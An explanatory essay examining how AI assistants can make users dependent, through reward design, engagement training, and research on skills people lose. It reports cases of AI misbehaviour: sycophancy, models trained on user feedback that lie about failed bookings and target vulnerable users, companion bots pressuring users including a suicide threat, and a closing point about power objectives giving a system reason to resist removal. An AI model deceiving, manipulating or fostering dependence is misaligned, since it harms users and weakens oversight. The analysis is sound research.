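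The reply also assumes that training produces the desires its designers intended. In a story by Yudkowsky (2024), humans discover a planet where Owners live off the work of Owned Ones. One reader suggested a better defence than the Owners give in the story. The reader argued that wild animals suffer when put to work because they already have other needs, whereas the Owned Ones have only the drives that the Owners trained into them, so they want to be owned. The reader accepted that this could be completely wrong if the training was less predictable than the Owners believed.

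The same dispute would arise if a superintelligence designed people. Petersen's view would forbid a superintelligence to rewrite living people's desires so that they enjoyed depending on it. His view less clearly forbids creating a new generation of humans who enjoy this dependence from the start, since they would have no earlier desires to override. Petersen shares the feeling that designing humans to be happy servants is wrong, but he finds it surprisingly hard to say why.

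## How reward design can favour dependence

Developers can train a system to keep people dependent without meaning to. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an assistant earns 1 for each request, and a user has a problem that comes up ten times a year. If the assistant solves it each time, the user returns ten times a year for good. If it teaches the user how to solve it, the user returns ten times in the first year and twice a year after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two policies are worth:

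- Solving: 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100
- Teaching: 10 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 + 18 = 28

Teaching never scores higher than solving under this reward. At a discount factor of 0.5, solving still leads 20 to 12, and at 0 the two policies tie. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert had to keep teaching to stop her novice from leaving, but this user comes back for the answers, so the assistant has no reason to teach.

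### What else a developer could reward

The developer could reward the user's approval instead. Suppose users approve of 90 percent of finished answers but only 60 percent of lessons, which take more effort. Solving then earns 90 approvals and teaching about 17. If the two rates were swapped, solving would still earn more, 60 to about 25, because total approvals also depend on the number of visits. Rewarding the average approval per answer would remove this bias, but the assistant would then teach only people who enjoy lessons.

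Rewarding an agent for the user's long-run results can favour either solving problems for the user or teaching the user to solve them. Suppose finished answers bring the user results worth 100 a year. A taught user gets only 80 in the first year, because lessons take time, but 105 in each later year from spotting problems sooner. Over ten years, solving is worth 1,000 and teaching 1,025. If the skill added less than about 2 a year, solving would earn more reward, because this reward favours independence only when independence improves the results.

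A test of what users can do without help most clearly favours teaching. It may favour teaching too much, because someone who has to file a form by midnight doesn't want a lesson.

| What the developer rewards | Solving | Teaching | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 28 | Count them |
| Total approval | 90 | 17 | Collect users' ratings |
| Long-run results | 1,000 | 1,025 | Follow users for years |
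| Problems solved alone after a year | 3 in 10 | 8 in 10 | Test users without the assistant |

Requests and ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but users rarely give ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. They also warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its answers.

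Testing how people perform without the assistant costs more. At $20 a test, comparing two versions of the assistant on 1,000 users each would cost $40,000, which a large developer could afford. But training needs many more scores. Han and colleagues used a million examples to train their reward model, a program that predicts how people will react to an answer. A million tests would cost $20 million, and the results would arrive a year late. Developers could more easily use such tests to choose which version to release than to train the assistant.

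### Planned and selected dependence

An assistant might avoid teaching users because it predicts that those who learn will ask for less help later. This is planned dependence, and it requires the system to consider what happens after the current conversation.

Dependence can also arise by selection, without any planning. Suppose a developer trains the assistant on single conversations and rewards approval. Finished answers get more approval than explanations, so training makes explanations rarer. Users then learn less and come back more often, even though the developer never rewarded return visits. Developers can increase this dependence by testing several versions and releasing the one that brings the most people back.

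Training a system to ignore future conversations should remove its motive to plan for dependence, but it would leave in place any habits that training selected because they foster dependence.

Researchers could look for the difference in several ways:

- They could train otherwise identical systems on single conversations and on long series of visits. If both avoid teaching equally, planning probably adds little.
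- They could tell the assistant that a user is about to leave for good. A system that planned for later requests would have nothing left to gain by withholding a lesson, while a habit would probably continue.
- They could mention a free course that never came up in training. If the assistant steered users away from it only when it expected them to return, that would suggest planning.

None of these tests is conclusive, because a system might disregard what researchers tell it, or might have learned different habits for departing users.

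### Preferences that the system can change

Another problem with rewarding approval is that the system can change what people approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing him one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen breaks even at the second step and gains from the third, so it will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

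Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the person's average reactions would be better in the long run after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't always help. A system that considers only the next click may recommend clickbait, which one that plans further ahead may avoid because users would stop trusting its recommendations.

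Something similar could happen to a person who wants to learn. Suppose a user gives a month of lessons 6 points and a month of finished answers 4. After three months of finished answers, the user loses interest in learning and gives each later month of them 9. Over a year, lessons would earn 72 points and finished answers 93. By the user's original standards, the finished answers would have earned 48.

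Using people's original preferences would not solve the problem, because the system would keep giving a conspiracy theorist conspiracy theories even after they changed their mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there. Using his final preferences would be no safer, because the system could influence them.

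They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either gave the system a reason to influence the person in unwanted ways or made it too cautious. The most careful one allows only policies that every version of the person would like at least as much as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves doing nothing as the only option.

The scores alone don't show which influence is acceptable. A piano student who hates scales and grows to love them could have the same scores as Bob, and few people would object to the teacher. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

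### Experiments on training with user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns when its reward comes from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-style conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

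Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The simulated users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, so the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit, using background notes which implied that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2 percent of the total, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Rewarding approval can therefore lead a system to exploit people who already depend on it. The experiment didn't test whether the system would make people dependent, because the simulated users had no skills to lose.

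The model learned harmful habits in conversations of only one or two steps, so learning them didn't require planning for later visits. Training over as many as ten steps added no significant harm, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. When they let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though that reasoning may not have produced the advice.

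The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Han and colleagues tested a related reward on Meta's real users in 2025. They chose hearts as the measure of approval partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Rewarding approval therefore also indirectly rewarded something correlated with return visits.

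Three versions of the chatbot differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. Compared with no weight, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and a larger one by 28 percent. Both weights lowered safety scores, and the larger one also clearly lowered helpfulness scores. Too much weight also led the model to add phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart when they end a conversation. A reward for approval can therefore encourage goodbyes as well as longer conversations.

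*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models raise their scores in unintended ways, explains that training on people's preferences can punish accurate answers that contradict a user. This can encourage sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The survey adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at working out what the user believes.

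*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that even with automated raters, training can amplify sycophancy when the raters' instructions treat validation or deference as supportive. An assistant that avoids correcting people gives them fewer chances to learn.

### Engagement as a reward

Some companies train chatbots to get people to use them more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a second model that predicted which replies paid raters would find more engaging. Meta also experimented with choosing some of the training examples by predicting whether a user would give a thumbs up or send another message within ten minutes.

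Training optimised each reply separately. Meta then ran an A/B test of each new version, giving it to randomly chosen users for a week and comparing them with users of the current version. It measured how regularly people used the chatbot and, among those who used it, how much. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch improved both measures, by as much as 8.8 percent for regularity and 19.4 percent for amount. Because Meta compared versions over a week of use, this process could select for dependence even if the model never planned beyond its next reply.

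Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on users' conversations, but the amount of use fell by 2.9 percent. Training had produced replies that the reward model overrated. Meta now aims to keep this win rate below 65 percent.

More use doesn't prove dependence. The model's success at following instructions rose from 59.2 to 84.8 percent over the same project, so people may have used it more because it was better. A week is also too short to show whether they gave up other company or lost the ability to manage without the chatbot.

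Rewarding a chatbot for long conversations might encourage it to express romantic interest or misrepresent its own sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs in which a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest lasted over 50 percent longer. Romance may not have caused the extra length, since people in long conversations may be more likely to become romantic. But a reward model trained on these logs to predict length could still give romantic replies high scores, and a chatbot trained on those scores would then produce more of them.

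Companion apps sometimes pressure people not to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes began unwanted sexual interactions. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Hiniker argues that companies profit from such designs, which exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship.

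Sixteen people are too few to show how common this behaviour is, and their diaries can't show what caused it. A reward for engagement could have produced it, but so could a company's written instructions or the many stories about desperate lovers in a model's training text. To find out, researchers would need to compare the companions before and after training and see what the company had rewarded.

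*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that companies are responsible for such results even if they didn't intend them, because attachment is a predictable effect of training a system to be warm and keep people engaged. It therefore proposes judging a company by whether it recognises the risk and reduces it. This seems the right test for selected dependence, which may arise without anyone planning it.

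### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version began flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

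Users in the A/B tests liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users were also more likely to return daily to the version that stood out in these tests.

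*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. Neither announcement gives figures on how well these changes worked.

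OpenAI also said that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about how long they spend. But it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In the solve-or-teach example, measuring success by return visits favours solving the problem over teaching the user, even if each visit lasts ten seconds, because a user who has learned to manage alone looks much like one who left dissatisfied.

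Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they resisted losing it. Fortune (2026) reports that they had already saved it from retirement once and protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Only about 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it daily, but Fortune estimates that this could be 100,000 people.

### Training as though people don't change

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, object more broadly to the habit in AI development of treating the world as a fixed source of feedback, for example by training a system on old data and an unchanging reward model. They call this approach solipsistic. In real use, people, institutions and other AI systems react to what the system does.

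Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people cannot eat at restaurants that have empty tables, even though each system has done what its developers asked. They argue that when a system exploits past patterns harder, others change their behaviour faster, and the patterns stop working sooner.

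Cooperation here means the process through which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. On this view, a superintelligence built in the solipsistic way is unlikely to take part in that process, however good it is at solving tasks.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how people would react to it, because its release would create situations without precedent and people would react to its predictions too. They add that people should have a say in decisions that affect them even if the predictions are right. This last point is strong, but it is about legitimacy, and a system could achieve what it was trained to achieve without giving people a say. Their argument also doesn't show that updating a system as people change would be enough. Meta, for example, kept retraining its character model on fresh conversations to increase engagement.

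Dependence may also be harder to notice than phantom bookings. The restaurants' reactions made the reservation systems less useful, which gave developers a reason to change them. But a user who forgets how to do something may come back more often, which makes the assistant look better.

Trivedi and colleagues give a closer example from radiology. Junior doctors learn from scans that an AI system has marked, senior doctors lose practice, and the system learns from the findings the doctors confirm. The doctors gradually get worse at catching the system's mistakes. Measuring how well doctors and AI perform together wouldn't show what the doctors could no longer do alone.

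Trivedi and colleagues propose testing AI systems with partners who adapt. A fixed set of problems would test only whether the assistant in the solve-or-teach example gets the answers right. Researchers could instead simulate users who learn from lessons and forget skills they don't practise. This would let them estimate in an afternoon how a year of finished answers would affect people, though they would first have to find out how quickly real people forget.

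## What has been measured in people who use AI assistants

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people manage after an AI assistant is taken away. In it, 354 Americans each worked through 15 fraction problems. Just over half of them had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost the assistant got 57 percent right, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had it. Those who had lost it also skipped more problems, 20 percent compared with 11.

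Part of that gap may come from how Liu and colleagues decided whom to count. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying, so the AI group may have kept more people who were bad at fractions. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they used a short test without AI instead. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

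Six points is a modest loss, but it appeared after only about 15 minutes with the assistant. The people without the assistant had spent those minutes practising, so those who used it may have missed some practice rather than become worse at fractions. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, and some may have stopped trying because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later got 65 percent right. Those who had asked for hints got 76 percent right, about the same as people who never had the assistant. All these groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand. But people in the AI group chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have cared more about learning.

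### Trials with longer tasks

Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several in which people learned less with AI, or no more than without it, including those by Shen and Tamkin, Barcaui, and Fan and colleagues. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped people learn.

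| Trial | People | Task with AI | Result without AI, compared with people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 667 adults | Fraction problems | 6 points lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Professional software engineers | Learning a new programming library | 17 percent lower on a quiz |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates | Studying with a chatbot | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
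| Fan and colleagues | 117 people | Writing essays | Better essays, but no detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | Studying for one session | 0.27 of a standard deviation higher |

A gain of 0.27 of a standard deviation would move an average student past about one in ten of the other students. A smaller gain remained a week later. Access to AI also made people more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the early gain may not be learning. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference between engineers who worked with the assistant and those who handed the job over to it.

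Testing whether an assistant's design makes the difference requires assigning designs at random, as Bastani and colleagues did in 2025 with high school students practising maths. Students who used ordinary GPT-4 did worse afterwards on their own, but the harm was smaller for those given a version built to guide them through the steps.

*StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors that planned lessons, wrote practice problems and taught students live for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The tutors never saw the final test, so they couldn't coach students on its questions. Students learned as much from the AI tutors as from human tutors, so using AI doesn't have to make people less able to manage alone.

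Trials rarely last long enough to show the effects of years of use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses 6,698 answers that maths students gave from 2020 to 2025 in supervised tests without AI. Students remembered less of what they had studied as AI became available. Software picked the test questions at random, but nobody assigned students to use AI, and a lot else changed in education over those years, so the decline may have other causes.

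### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users who used AI every day from more than thirty AI assistants. Some participants were blocked for one day and the rest for two weeks. About 84 percent of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI system. Their working hours did not change significantly. Zhao and colleagues measured time and not output, so the group may have needed the assistants less than expected, or may have got less done in the same hours.

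Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The two-week group also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 each, though neither difference had been significant at the end of the block. Only 442 of the 625 people answered this last survey, and feeling competent is different from being able to do the work.

Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This puts a rough upper limit on their dependence, measured by what they would lose without it. A freelancer who would lose $500 a week without ChatGPT would be unlikely to sign up, so the trial probably missed the people who depend on AI most.

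### Companions and advice

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Исследование* (Век, 2026) gives the sample size as 15,925. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would have a strong in-person friendship.

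A separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, also found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to it than to certain friends or family members.

In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup warns that it can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

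Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and AI companions have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people try a companion, and so do a quarter of the others. Of the 325 users, 150 (46 percent) are lonely. Of the 675 non-users, 150 (22 percent) are lonely. Users are about twice as likely to be lonely because lonely people were more likely to try a companion.

Researchers could test whether AI companions affect loneliness by choosing at random who gets one and measuring loneliness later. The trial by Zhao and colleagues took general assistants away from people who used them mostly for work, so it doesn't test this.

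### Conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in what people type. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the public site for Anthropic's model Claude. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on several scales, each with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe.

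Three of the scales measure what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs or leads them to hand over moral judgments or personally important decisions to the AI system. Other scales cover conditions that might increase this risk, including reliance. A user counts as moderately reliant if they have difficulty functioning without the AI system, are distressed when it is unavailable and bring many of their problems to it. A severely reliant user can't function without it.

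Sharma and colleagues describe 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about one in 390 of the total. In roughly a quarter of these, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 of all conversations (0.076 percent), and the other two severe risks were rarer. Signs that the harm had already happened were rarer still. For instance, some people sent a partner a message that Claude had written and came back to say they regretted it.

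These are shares of conversations, which could be very different from shares of people. Someone who can't get through the day without Claude might have fifty conversations a week and mention this dependence in only one. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would fail only on the severe cases.

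Anthropic employed two of the four authors, supplied the conversations, and built the chatbot and the models that rated it. The company might prefer low numbers, although it gains little from publishing results like these. Other researchers can apply the published classification prompts to conversations with other chatbots, but they can't check these private conversations.

Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings. If assistants made fewer plain mistakes, users would also have had fewer to complain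 about, and troubled conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They also did so when they seemed to have already adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted against their own values. This fits the earlier worry that rewarding approval can favour reliance, but Sharma and colleagues report these ratings for the three risks, not for reliance itself.

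They also don't treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A person could therefore come to depend on Claude for all their arithmetic, be happy about it, and not be counted in these figures.

### Testing the assistants

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 AI models instead of their users. They wanted to know whether a model:

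- asks clarifying questions
- respects unusual values
- corrects misinformation
- leaves important decisions to the user
- encourages learning
- turns down close personal or professional relationships.

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. Software then picked 500 varied messages from the best 2,000. Another model, o3, scored the assistants' replies out of 10 by deducting points. In the learning test, for example, a reply lost 7 points for giving the complete answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, o3's scores were closer to their average than individual people's scores were.

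The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5 percent, with Claude 4.1 Opus at 62 and GPT-5 at 43. Anthropic's models averaged about 60 percent on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 26 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. But Anthropic's models did worst at respecting unusual values, such as a strong preference for palindromes. Their scores also changed a lot between generations. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94 percent on turning down close relationships, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13. Scores can change that much, so these results for models from 2025 and earlier are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 behave.

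In the learning test, the imaginary user asks for guidance and says not to give the answer. The typical reply explained the steps and then gave the answer anyway. This is bad teaching, but hardly an attempt to withhold anything. The test also doesn't show whether a model would offer a lesson to someone who asked only for the answer, which is the more common situation. Each test has a single reply, so it can't show what happens to a user who comes back every week.

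### Dependence in reported incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected cases where something had clearly gone wrong. They searched two public databases, which together held 3,754 records of AI incidents, for cases involving systems that act for users or talk with them. After removing duplicates and checking the news reports behind each case, they kept 695 cases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. A case could belong to several kinds.

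Unhealthy dependence appeared in 54 of the 695 cases, or about 8 percent. In 49 of the 54, the user took part at every step, and most of these cases involved people who had grown emotionally attached to chatbots. In the other five, the system did more on its own.

One of those five was a Tesla driver who had come to depend on the car's Autopilot system, which he had used for months and praised in videos. On his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings to take the wheel before it drove under a lorry.

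Wang and colleagues stress that their counts don't show how common each failure is. The databases depend on journalists, who are more likely to report deaths and lawsuits than someone slowly forgetting how to write a letter. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

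### Whether the system keeps people dependent

The trials provide decent evidence that some ways of using AI leave people less able to work without it, at least for a while. They provide very little evidence about whether any system acts to keep people that way. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had set up the assistant to give answers immediately, and it had no apparent reason to withhold anything, but people still did worse without it. We would therefore expect to measure a loss of skill whether a system keeps people dependent or just does as they ask.

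A test of the second claim would have to vary whether the assistant loses anything when the user becomes independent, and keep everything else the same. One way is to tell the assistant that some users are about to leave for good. Researchers would first have to check that the assistant can teach the skill when asked, because an assistant that can't teach it isn't withholding a lesson.

Suppose the assistant mentions a lasting solution to 60 percent of users who are leaving but only 50 percent of those who will be back. About 390 conversations of each kind would usually be enough to detect that difference. If it mentioned the solution to 50 percent of both groups, it would be a mediocre teacher, but it wouldn't be treating returning users differently. To show that the assistant had lowered users' outside option, researchers would also need to show that those who didn't hear about the solution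 were less able to cope alone afterwards.

This test would miss habits selected by training, because an assistant with such habits might treat both groups alike. To find those habits, a developer could train two versions that differ only in whether training rewards return visits, and give each to randomly chosen people for a few months. The developer would then take both versions away and test what people could do without them. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the second fraction experiment would take about 400 people per version. Paying all 800 to stay off AI for two weeks would cost $64,000, at the $40 per person per week that Zhao and colleagues offered.

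If people did worse after using the version rewarded for return visits, that reward would have made them more dependent, whether or not anyone had planned it. If the developer, knowing this, still released that version because users kept coming back, it would be keeping them dependent.

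## Objectives and rules meant to leave people able to do without the system

A developer that doesn't want to keep people dependent could reward an assistant for increasing what people are able to do. The developer would first need a way to measure that, preferably one that doesn't require knowing what each person wants.

### Counting what a person can bring about

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow. Mutual information is how much you learn about one thing, in bits, when someone tells you another. If A is the person's action and S is the state it leads to, then:

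empowerment = max I(A; S)

The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions. In a predictable world, where the same action always leads to the same state, empowerment equals log₂ n, where n is the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can walk to any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8, and someone who can reach only four has 2 bits.

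Unreliable equipment lowers the figure. A person who can take a lift to either of two rooms has 1 bit, but only about half a bit if the lift goes to the wrong room 11 percent of the time.

The measure doesn't account for which rooms are worth visiting, so four broom cupboards count as much as a kitchen, a bedroom, a library and a garden.

### With the assistant and without it

A person with an obedient assistant can reach many states, but can no longer reach most of them if the assistant stops obeying. We therefore need to measure both aided empowerment (what the person can bring about with the system) and unaided empowerment (what they can bring about without it).

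Suppose an assistant looks after a building where its user can reach four rooms by the stairs. The assistant could maintain the stairs, or replace them with a lift that reaches eight rooms but that only the assistant can operate.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the stairs | 4 rooms, 2 bits | 4 rooms, 2 bits |
| Replace them with a lift | 8 rooms, 3 bits | 1 room, 0 bits |

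An assistant trained to raise aided empowerment, meaning what its user can do with its help, would install the lift. The user would then be unable to leave the room without the lift, even though nobody had rewarded the assistant for making anyone dependent. An assistant trained only to raise unaided empowerment, or what the user can do without its help, would maintain the stairs but have no reason to carry anything up them.

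The developer could weight the two figures by how likely the assistant is to fail. If it fails with probability q, the lift is worth 3(1 − q) bits on average and the stairs are worth 2, so the stairs are better only when q is above one third. A reliable assistant would still install the lift, and its user would be stuck if the assistant ever failed.

Setting a minimum for unaided empowerment seems safer. The assistant could raise aided empowerment as much as it liked, provided that its user could always reach four rooms alone. It would then build the lift next to the stairs instead of replacing them. This wouldn't end domination in Pettit's sense, because even a kind assistant would still be able to brick up the stairs. Someone would also have to decide which abilities the minimum covers, since people are happy to lose some of them.

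### Training assistants to empower people

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical except in very small worlds, so researchers use substitutes. Du and colleagues' method, *AvE* (2020), lets a simulated person act at random and measures how much the final states vary. If the person keeps bumping into a box, moving the box makes the final states more varied, so the assistant learns to do that without guessing where the person wants to go. The method couldn't outperform an assistant that already knew the person's goal, so it is most useful when the goal is hard to infer.

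Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), instead train a neural network to recognise which states follow from which of the person's actions. The assistant must observe those actions, which can be difficult in practice. They also warn that raising empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. A gambler who asks an assistant to block betting sites wants fewer options, but an assistant trained this way would count the block as a loss. Reversing the sign of the reward, which they note is trivial, would train the assistant to make someone as powerless as possible.

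*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer. To make training examples, the method takes code that people have written and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. It keeps the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of about 0.77, and all four about 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop before the fourth, where the programmer has a real choice.

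This should suit experienced programmers, who gain little from typing routine code again. It may suit beginners less well, because they still need to practise writing much of the code that others find predictable.

Both earlier methods use aided empowerment, since they calculate what the person's actions lead to while the assistant is also acting. Better results with the assistant therefore don't show that people could manage without it. To test that, researchers would have to take the assistant away, as they did in the fraction experiments.

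### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making human power the goal of an AI system. They count the goals a person could attain, whatever those goals might be, so the system doesn't need to learn which ones the person actually has. If V(g) is the chance that the person would attain goal g if they tried, their measure of power, with its usual setting, is:

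power = log₂ of the sum of V(g)² over all possible goals

Eight goals that someone could attain for certain give 3 bits, just as eight rooms did. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, which has four possible outcomes with probability one half each, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The probabilities also account for people's mistakes and limited information, so a system can increase someone's power by explaining things clearly.

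The system adds up power across people in a way that protects those with least. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the formula with its simplest setting is:

combined power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−power) over all people

Two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the score falls to about 0.9, although the total is the same. However much power the first person gained, the score couldn't rise above 1 while the second had only 1 bit.

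Heitzig and Potham want the system to maximise this score "softly", choosing better actions more often instead of always choosing the best. With one possible setting, if one of two options has half the expected loss of the other, the system picks it 80 percent of the time. They intend this to limit the harm from over-optimising, since an action may look perfect only because of a flaw in the measure.

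Heitzig and Potham also have the system assume that people expect the worst from it unless it has made a commitment. This gives it a reason to make commitments, for example by labelling its buttons or promising to respond to certain commands. They expect the system to follow orders, accept correction, avoid irreversible changes, and protect people and itself from harm.

Both versions measure aided power, because the chance of attaining a goal depends on what the system itself will do. Removing a system that had become essential would therefore count as a large loss of human power, which could become a problem if it led the system to protect itself. People's ability to switch the system off would count in favour of letting them do so, but only as one goal among many. For example, adding a ninth attainable goal to eight raises power only from 3 bits to about 3.17.

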